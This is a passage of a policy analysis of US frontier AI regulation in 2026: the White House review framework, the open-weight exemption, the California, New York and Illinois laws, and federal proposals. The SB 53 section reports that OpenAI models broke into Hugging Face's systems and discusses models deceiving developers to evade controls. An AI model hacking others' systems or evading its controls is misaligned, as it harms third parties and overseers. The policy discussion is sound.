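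The June shutdown gave developers an example of what could happen if they displeased the government. Two weeks later, OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and OpenAI went ahead the next day, 13 days late. The company did not want this kind of process to "become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

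GPT-5.6 appears to be the only release delayed by a review rather than an export order, and the delay came before officials had finished the framework. Google also gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions no delay in that case.

Critics on the left and right have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress accepted that no single step had created a licence, but argued that the steps together amounted to one, which a president could use to hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's. PYMNTS quoted Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, as calling the approvals "almost vibes-based".

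The legal objection is that the administration cannot create a permit system without a statute. An article in Just Security argued that courts would immediately stop any attempt. That may be right about formal permits, but the government doesn't need them if developers expect to receive an export-control letter for refusing to cooperate. A developer could sue, but winning would be of little use if the ruling came long after its planned launch.

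A formal licence might suit developers better than the present arrangement, which imposes much of the delay of licensing without its protections. An applicant for a licence can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Some of the bills now before Congress would write reviews into law.

### Who has read the rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with industry. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended the discussion of the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. The accounts differ on how many small firms took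 part, but in all of them the largest developers had the best access.

On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They warned that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and "enable regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, called the secrecy an advantage for firms already established in the market.

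Part of that advantage is time, because a company that knows the terms can set up secure storage and access logs long before it has a model to submit. If this takes two months, a newcomer that learns the terms only when its model is ready would launch two months later than a prepared rival, even if both models pass. The companies that commented on the draft could also ask for requirements that fit what they already did. Customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, which is a particular worry for developers of open models.

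Not having seen the rules is most plausibly a disadvantage for developers that are about to catch up with the leaders, and there are few of those. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, so most small firms would have nothing to comply with. Trump's order also lets developers ask whether a model is covered while they are still building it. None of the critics named a company that had lost a customer or delayed a product because it had not seen the rules.

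The government could remove much of the disadvantage without exposing its tests. Keeping test questions secret has a clear purpose, because a developer who knew them could train a model to hide its abilities. The reason for keeping the length of a review or the rules for storing a model secret is less clear. The coalition accepted that officials might have to withhold some portions of the framework and asked for the standards, requirements and operational details.

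### Why open-weight models are exempt

Officials do not appear to have explained the exemption in public. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) learned of the exemption from three unnamed people. They described an administration that wanted to control security risks without regulating so heavily that the US lost the technology race to China, and noted that open models were still less capable than the best US ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, suggested another motive in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

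Reviewing an open-weight model before release is practical, because its developer still controls the parameters and can give the government a copy as easily as a closed developer can. A test at that stage is arguably more useful for an open model, because its developer cannot withdraw it later. The security case for the exemption therefore depends mostly on how far open models are behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open and foreign models were four to seven months behind the US frontier, according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* (summer 2026). On 16 October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Anthropic's partners began using Mythos Preview in April. If Epoch's estimate held for that model, an open equivalent would arrive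 in October or November, and an equivalent of Fable 5 in December or January. These dates are rough because some models can have a larger lead than others.

If open developers work independently, a 30-day review takes up about a seventh of the time in which defenders have the better tool. If they instead learn by distillation from the closed model, the delay slows them too, and defenders lose less. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, doubted that limits on US models justified the burden on law-abiding defenders. "It's not like we're buying ourselves five to ten years," he told CyberScoop.

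Attackers don't necessarily need the best model. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre found that the attacks were new only in being faster, cheaper and more persistent, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

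So open models can still be harmful even with a six-month lag. But the White House framework would not have covered most cheap models even without the exemption, because it applies only to state-of-the-art ones. Resold access is a separate problem that developers can reduce by checking who their customers are. The centre's findings support faster repairs, including through the clearinghouse, more than they support extending the review to every open model.

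### American and Chinese open models

A US rule could require an American developer to submit an open model before release, but it could not require this of Moonshot, which makes Kimi, or Alibaba, which makes Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models.

The Chinese models are also stronger. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). Those scores measure more than hacking, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch's. But they suggest that reviewing only US open models would currently achieve little,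 because an attacker who couldn't get Ergo could download Kimi.

That would change if an American company prepared an open model that was better at hacking than any Chinese one. The exemption would then let the company release it without a government test. An exemption for models below a set capability level would avoid this problem and still spare most open developers. It would also treat developers more equally, since closed and open models with the same abilities would both go through the review.

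The administration has considered other measures against Chinese models. One was an order that would let US companies host the models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was using the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations with which US companies may not trade certain goods or technology without a licence. Officials also discussed an advisory to discourage people from using the models. These measures could affect the behaviour of American companies but not of attackers.

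The framework may help Chinese developers a little. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could give Chinese companies a "boost". A participating US developer of closed models may wait up to 30 days before even its partners can use a model, while the Chinese developer Moonshot can release one at any time.

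### What defenders and small firms get from open models

Any restriction on open models would also affect people who use them for defence. A security team can run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send confidential code to an outside company, and it can keep using the model even if a government orders the developer to shut it off.

Closed models can also be expensive and restrictive. Eran Kinsbruner of the software security firm Checkmarx told CyberScoop that a scan with GPT-5.5 used almost all of the paid allowance in 26 minutes and produced only a list of possible threats. Kinsbruner also complained that the model's safeguards allowed scans of local files but not of online code repositories, where many developers keep their work. An open model would avoid the usage charges and let a security team set its own limits, though a large one needs expensive hardware. It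 is uncertain how many defenders have chosen open models.

For small firms that build products on other companies' models, a low-cost open model can determine whether a product is affordable. Nolan reported that developers of open models were divided about the exemption. Some saw fewer regulatory obstacles for companies trying to catch up, while others feared that customers would move to "government-approved" closed models. Some companies were unsure whether they could submit an open model voluntarily.

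These benefits are a strong reason not to restrict open models that people already use. They are a weaker reason to oppose testing before release, which would delay a new model by a month but not affect existing ones. For a small developer, though, the secure storage and limits on staff access might be a greater burden than the delay.

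## California, New York and Illinois laws and their size thresholds

Three US states have made binding rules for frontier developers and, unlike the White House, have published them. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays some duties until 2028. None exempts open-weight models, but all three apply their heaviest duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

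### What the laws have in common

The definitions of frontier developers are almost identical in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025; an unofficial copy of the statute), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A frontier developer trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts the model). It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including revenue unrelated to AI.

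A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision. The developer must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish any major change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

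The company largely decides what the framework promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. The laws therefore do less to solve the problem in the earlier example, where each of two firms gains by cutting its safeguards. A firm can still cut them if it publishes a weaker framework and explains why. A strict framework also exposes a company to fines for lapses that would be legal under a lax one, so the same duty can burden the more careful firm more.

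Still, the laws make it harder for developers to cut safeguards quietly. A developer now violates the law if it makes a false statement about catastrophic risk or breaks a published promise. Rivals, customers and journalists can also compare developers' frameworks.

### Where the laws differ

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
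| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

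In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For other incidents, California counts the deadline from the discovery of the incident, while the 72-hour period in New York and Illinois can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

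New York requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", and Illinois requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company has to publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

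Lawyers at Skadden described the result as an emerging patchwork (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). For now the three states' laws are fairly compatible. A company can write one detailed framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. Two registrations and one audit are the main duties it can't combine with others.

Complying with the three laws could become more expensive if their thresholds diverge. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. New York's office will report from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029, and their reports will include any changes they recommend to their state's law. New York's office can also add reporting requirements by regulation. Congress could replace all three laws with a federal one, and the states have partly prepared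 for that. California and New York can accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, while Illinois would accept federal compliance for its whole act if the federal rule also required independent audits.

### Three developers under three laws

The table shows which states would impose each duty on three hypothetical companies once all three laws are fully in force. The first has $20 billion in revenue and trains frontier models. The second is a smaller lab that trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but has $300 million in revenue. The third is a start-up that adapts someone else's model to read medical invoices.

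| Duty | $20 billion developer | $300 million lab | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | All three | None | None |
| Basic facts about each new model | All three | All three | None |
| Summaries of risk assessments for each new model | All three | None | None |
| Regular summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | All three | None | None |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | All three | All three | None |
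| No false statements about catastrophic risk | All three | All three | None |
| Registration and a share of the regulator's costs | New York, Illinois | None | None |
| Independent audit | Illinois | None | None |
| Protection for safety staff who report dangers | California, Illinois | California, Illinois | None |
| Fines for violations | All three | None | None |

If the developer with $20 billion in revenue learns of a critical incident on 1 March 2028, it has until 4 March to report it to New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to report it to California. If it fails to report to all three states, and each failure is its first, the fines could total up to $3 million, or 0.015% of its revenue. Fines of that size won't deter a company that expects to gain from delay, though the publicity might.

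The $300 million lab has to publish seven facts with each model, including its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. None of them describes a danger. They would fit in a page or two of the document that developers usually publish with a model.

The lab also has to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the fines in all three statutes apply only to large frontier developers. In California, a safety employee who suffers retaliation can sue a frontier developer of any size.

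The start-up has no duties because it did not train a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models.

Fine-tuning a frontier model is a slightly harder case because the total computation behind the model includes its original training. California and New York cover a company only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois's wording is less clear, and a lawyer could try to argue that a company that fine-tunes a frontier model has trained one. Even if that argument succeeded, a start-up would have only the lighter duties of the $300 million lab.

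### What compliance costs

There seems to be no official or academic estimate of what a company will spend to comply with these laws. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, but gave no figure. Belfield assumed that only a few very rich companies could afford to train frontier models, and that this would remain true because progress would keep requiring more computation.

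A rough calculation supports the first assumption. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train models, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The $5 million annual compliance cost from the earlier example would be about 4% of the cost of that training run and 0.025% of the $20 billion developer's revenue.

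Most of the duties are closer to a fixed cost than to a percentage of sales:

- The framework, its yearly review and the registrations cost about the same at any size.
- Risk assessments and model reports grow with the number of models a company releases, and a small company may release as many as a large one.
- Incident reports grow with the number of incidents, which probably rises with use.
- An audit costs more for a company with many models and contractors, but part of its price is fixed.

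The regulators' fees could fall into either group. New York and Illinois divide their administrative costs among large developers "pro rata", but the statutes do not specify whether each company's share depends on its revenue, its number of models or something else. If five companies split a $5 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million, but a company just over the threshold would pay much less if they split it by revenue.

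Established developers have probably already done much of this work. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks before the law required them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor commissioned, argued that disclosure costs companies fairly little because they already collect much of the information for their own use. That is true of the leading developers, but a company that crosses the revenue threshold without a framework has to create one from scratch.

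The price of an Illinois audit is especially uncertain. Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no independent private market for such audits exists yet. If only five to ten US companies are at the frontier, as Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated, each auditor will have few possible clients. The law bars developers from making payment depend on the result, but an auditor may still worry about losing a client.

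### Do the laws crush start-ups?

As written, the statutes do not crush start-ups. A company that builds on another developer's model has no duties, and one that spends $140 million on a training run can afford to publish seven facts about the result. The expensive duties begin only when a company has both a frontier model and more than half a billion dollars in revenue, and it's hard to call such a company a start-up in the usual sense.

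The laws could still burden small companies indirectly. The Illinois law requires an auditor to assess the internal controls that cover a large developer's staff and contractors. A ten-person company that labels data or tests models for that developer may therefore have to keep more records or accept stricter security terms. Hospitals and banks may also start asking all AI suppliers for something like a safety framework, even those that only adapt a model.

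No published study seems to have measured whether this is happening. There is also an opposite effect, because a start-up can give a customer the published framework and audit report for the model it uses instead of writing its own. That would help answer questions about the underlying model, but would help less with questions about the start-up's own changes to it.

### Staying below a threshold

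A growing company may decide that crossing a threshold is not worthwhile. The best-known evidence comes from France, where several labour rules begin at 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and unusually few just above.

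They estimated that the rules cost the firms they covered about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. The French economy lost 3.4% of GDP if wages were slow to fall, and 1.3% if they could adjust freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost less, while small firms gained because the rules held back their competitors.

The finding is good evidence that firms respond to thresholds, but AI companies may not respond to the same degree. A French firm with 49 workers can avoid the rules by not hiring one more, whereas an AI company would have to turn away revenue. It can't avoid the rules by splitting in two, because the state laws count affiliates together. If compliance costs $5 million and the company keeps 20% of each extra dollar as profit, it needs $25 million in extra revenue to recover the cost. Stopping at $500 million would then make sense only for a company that expected its revenue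 to end up between $500 million and $525 million. A company whose revenue doubles every year would probably go from below that range to above it in a single year.

The computation threshold is easier to avoid. A developer that stops training a model at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties for that model, whatever the developer's revenue. The laws count fine-tuning and later training towards the threshold, but not computation used while answering, so the model could still gain ability from that computation, as o1 did. It is unclear whether any developer has deliberately stayed below the threshold.

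### Revenue or computation?

New York has used both methods of deciding which companies are large. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the version of RAISE that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 counted a developer as large if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computation to train such models. That version also covered models that cost more than $5 million to train by distillation.

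Hochul had signed the act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she approved the new version on 27 March 2026 (Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026)). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Companies had about nine months' notice of the new terms, but the act had changed substantially before it applied.

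If the $300 million lab had spent $150 million on computation, the original act would have made it a large developer with a full set of duties. Under the amended act, it publishes its seven facts and faces no fine.

Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford to comply, while the computation used to train a model is a rough guide to what the model can do. Bommasani and colleagues recommended choosing a threshold that fits the purpose of the rule, and thought that one based on revenue or staff could suit a rule meant to protect start-ups. For frontier AI in general, however, they advised against relying on a developer's size. They argued that small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models, and that a size test alone could catch a huge company that was only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid this last problem because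 a company must also train a frontier model to be covered.

Replacing revenue with computation would not have caught DeepSeek's best-known model from that period. The company's technical report for DeepSeek-V3 (2024) lists 37 billion parameters in use at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, for the main training run. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to

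6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a thirtieth of the state threshold.

A developer can estimate how much computation it will use before training starts, so it knows early which duties it will have, but outsiders can check the figure only with help from whoever runs the computers. Revenue is easier to verify from accounts, but it takes effect later because the laws look at the previous calendar year. A lab whose revenue first passes the threshold after a product launch in February 2027 will not become a large developer until January 2028.

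Both thresholds will also cover different companies over time. As developers learn to get more from each operation, dangerous models may need fewer than 10²⁶ operations and so fall below the laws' threshold. But cheaper chips will let more companies reach that number, perhaps with models that are ordinary by then. The revenue threshold isn't adjusted for inflation. At 3% inflation, $500 million will be worth about $372 million in today's money after ten years, so the law will gradually cover smaller companies.

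Bommasani and colleagues thought computation worked best as a first filter, followed by a closer look at the models above the threshold. Thresholds based on risk test results would match the danger more directly, but a developer learns those results only after training, and experts still disagree about which tests to trust. A filter at 10²⁶ would miss an efficient model like DeepSeek's, so a government that filters by computation would need a lower threshold or another way to notice such models.

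### Dangerous models from exempt companies

The exemption for smaller labs weakens security. If the $300 million lab's model is as good at hacking as the leaders' models, the lab is like firm B in the earlier example, where only firm A faces a fine. In most cases the lab does not have to report an incident until serious harm has occurred, and these laws do not fine it for failing to report.

California's legislature acknowledged this problem when it wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state might then need more legislation. How serious the gap is now depends on how many companies have a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue, and there seems to be no public list of them. The most likely examples are well-funded labs that sell little so far, since investors' money does not count as revenue.

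New York's law also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Few universities could pay for 10²⁶ operations, so the exemption probably matters less for now.

State laws may also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. New York's act covers frontier models that operate even partly in the state, which could include a Chinese open-weight model running on a computer in Manhattan. But a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no US assets.

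A narrower exemption could close some of the gap within the US. Lawmakers could exempt smaller labs from audits, registration and regular reports, but still require a risk assessment for every frontier model. A lab that can pay $140 million for training can probably pay for some testing, and a public agency could help one that can't. This would raise costs for a few companies without affecting start-ups that adapt other developers' models.

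### SB 53 in its first year

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any rules it found unclear before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law's requirements were minimal: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The California attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law.

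In September the group accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders made these accusations after comparing OpenAI's conduct with its published promises, which is how a disclosure law is supposed to work. But the accusations don't establish a violation, and no SB 53 penalty appears to have followed by early December.

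SB 53 did not cover the most serious incident of the year, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered this gap a mistake. It results from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of a model or loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm generally has to come from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no such harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it.

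New York and Illinois copied this definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. For defenders, the definition is a larger weakness than the difference between 15 days and 72 hours. Hugging Face and companies like it would benefit most from early reports of break-ins that stop well short of a catastrophe. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

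Other developers' compliance is difficult to judge. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary of them is not due until 1 January 2027. A low number could mean that the models were safe, that companies did not report incidents, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of what went wrong.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the rest of the industry. In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the office's *It’s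 the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

The suit also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is an old legal claim against conduct that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. It has no revenue or computation threshold, and SB 53 leaves such claims in place, so the $300 million lab could face one too. However, developers get little advance guidance about which safeguards are enough, because a court decides that after the harm has happened.

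## Proposals for a single federal standard and the charge of regulatory capture

Congress could replace the three state laws with one federal standard. It had not done so by early December 2026, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the head of Google DeepMind had described the rules they wanted, and members of Congress had put forward three major proposals. Critics fear regulatory capture because the companies that would have to obey a federal law are helping to shape it. Some expect the rules to be too burdensome for smaller rivals, and others think they will be too weak to restrain the companies that helped write them.

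### What the companies asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposed to write the parts that the state laws share into federal law, along with an Illinois-style yearly audit of large developers. Its main addition was a mandatory pre-release evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models by agreement with developers. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

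A deadline prevents an agency from holding back a model indefinitely without giving a reason. But as Khan (2026) pointed out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, the test then binds developers only when CAISI finishes its evaluation in time. If CAISI could finish four evaluations a quarter and developers submitted seven models, three could go on sale without a completed evaluation. Congress could weaken the rule further by cutting CAISI's budget.

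In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that included "pre-deployment evaluation gates", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. A gate might only require a model to be tested before release, as in the June plan, or it might require the model to pass the test.

Anthropic's June framework would have let an agency block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A draft bill that the company later circulated to lawmakers, which Politico published on 16 October, would make blocking a model much harder. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explained that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have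 to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale.

The June shutdown makes the need for a court order easier to understand. A judge would probably have asked the commerce secretary for evidence before customers lost access, and defenders would have had some warning. However, a dangerous model could stay available during the court proceedings. The provisional emergency measures in Anthropic's June framework addressed this problem better.

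Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had published a plan by mid-July. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all supported outside testing, preferred US leadership to a patchwork of state rules, and wanted a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. The power to restrict access is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's June plan, which gave CAISI no power to block a release.

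Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) called for mandatory government testing of AI at the "true frontier" before release. Governments would set the safety standards and could tighten control in steps, beginning with requests for information and extra tests. If those were not enough, they could restrict a developer's access to computing power or bring dangerous capabilities under stronger public control.

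### What members of Congress proposed

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The proposals differ on who tests the models and what a model has to achieve.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues described this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

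The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. On-site evaluators might have had a better chance of noticing the danger behind the Hugging Face breach, which involved a model OpenAI had not released. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies, and would let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

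The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Maloy is the only Republican who supports it, and neither of the other two proposals has formal Republican support.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | CAISI, with outside assessors for regular reviews | The developer decides | Replaced |
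| Anthropic, June | Independent outsiders | Government agency | Replaced only if the federal law is at least as strong |
| Anthropic, October draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court | Replaced |
| Microsoft, December | Government, companies and qualified outsiders | Government, in steps | No position in its executive summary |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government | Stronger laws remain |
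| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government, which must approve each release | Stronger laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary | Stronger laws remain |

All of these proposals concentrate on the most advanced models, but they set their scope differently. Anthropic's June framework combined a computation threshold with high financial cutoffs. OpenAI would limit testing to "the most capable frontier models" and gave no figure. The original FRONTIER Act of July set duties in tiers by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft would also involve companies that train no models, for instance by asking providers of computing power to check who rents very large amounts of it.

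### Whether state law survives

The politics of preemption changed quickly, as the FRONTIER Act shows. In June, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte released a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The act would have replaced laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, but left state child safety laws alone. Trahan's revised version lets stronger state laws stand, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

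Preemption could make rules more equal. One federal definition would stop two states from treating the same model differently, and a developer could register once and pay for one audit. A federal statute might also last longer than state laws that three legislatures can amend separately.

Timing is the main difficulty. Khan found that OpenAI's plan specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and testing organisations that the rest of the plan depends on. For example, OpenAI wanted evaluators to track recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. There is no agreed way to measure this, and the plan left CAISI to develop one with help from developers and others.

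If Congress cancelled the state laws on 1 January 2027 and CAISI then needed two years to develop its tests, developers would have neither state duties nor a working federal test during those two years. Publication duties would be less of a problem because Congress could copy existing ones, and Khan thought they were the part of the plan closest to being ready. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act draft matters less because the state laws would stay in force.

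Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only on the day an equivalent federal duty begins. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which may have meant something similar. But a court might have to decide whether a framework is "in place" when the president signs it, when CAISI publishes its methods, or when CAISI completes its first evaluation.

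Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that helped lead the campaign to publish the White House framework, wanted stricter conditions. ARI argued that a federal law should preempt state laws on frontier AI only if the federal law includes mandatory standards, serious testing and a fair procedure for restricting dangerous models. Even then, preemption should cover only the specific functions that Congress takes over, and compliance with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed.

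A federal ceiling is more predictable for developers than a federal minimum, which any state can add to, but it also makes mistakes last longer. Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also displace state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim also reported that, unlike the original FRONTIER Act, the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

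### OpenAI's plan for cyber defenders

OpenAI has made the most detailed offer to defenders, in three stages. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), aimed to give more defenders access to AI tools, with different levels of access for vetted defenders. Hospitals, school districts, water utilities and local governments often can't run such tools themselves, so the plan would reach them through security contractors and other intermediaries. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* noted that this could help smaller organisations but would make the intermediaries responsible for more oversight. A contractor with access to hundreds of customers' systems is also an attractive target.

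In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (3 September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cyber products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. A subsidy can partly make up for uncertain access. In the earlier hospital example, the risk of losing access made the tool's expected value about 7 less than its cost, so a subsidy of 10 would make adoption worthwhile. But the subsidy would not protect the hospital from a sudden order against the developer, and OpenAI could end the programme without anyone's approval.

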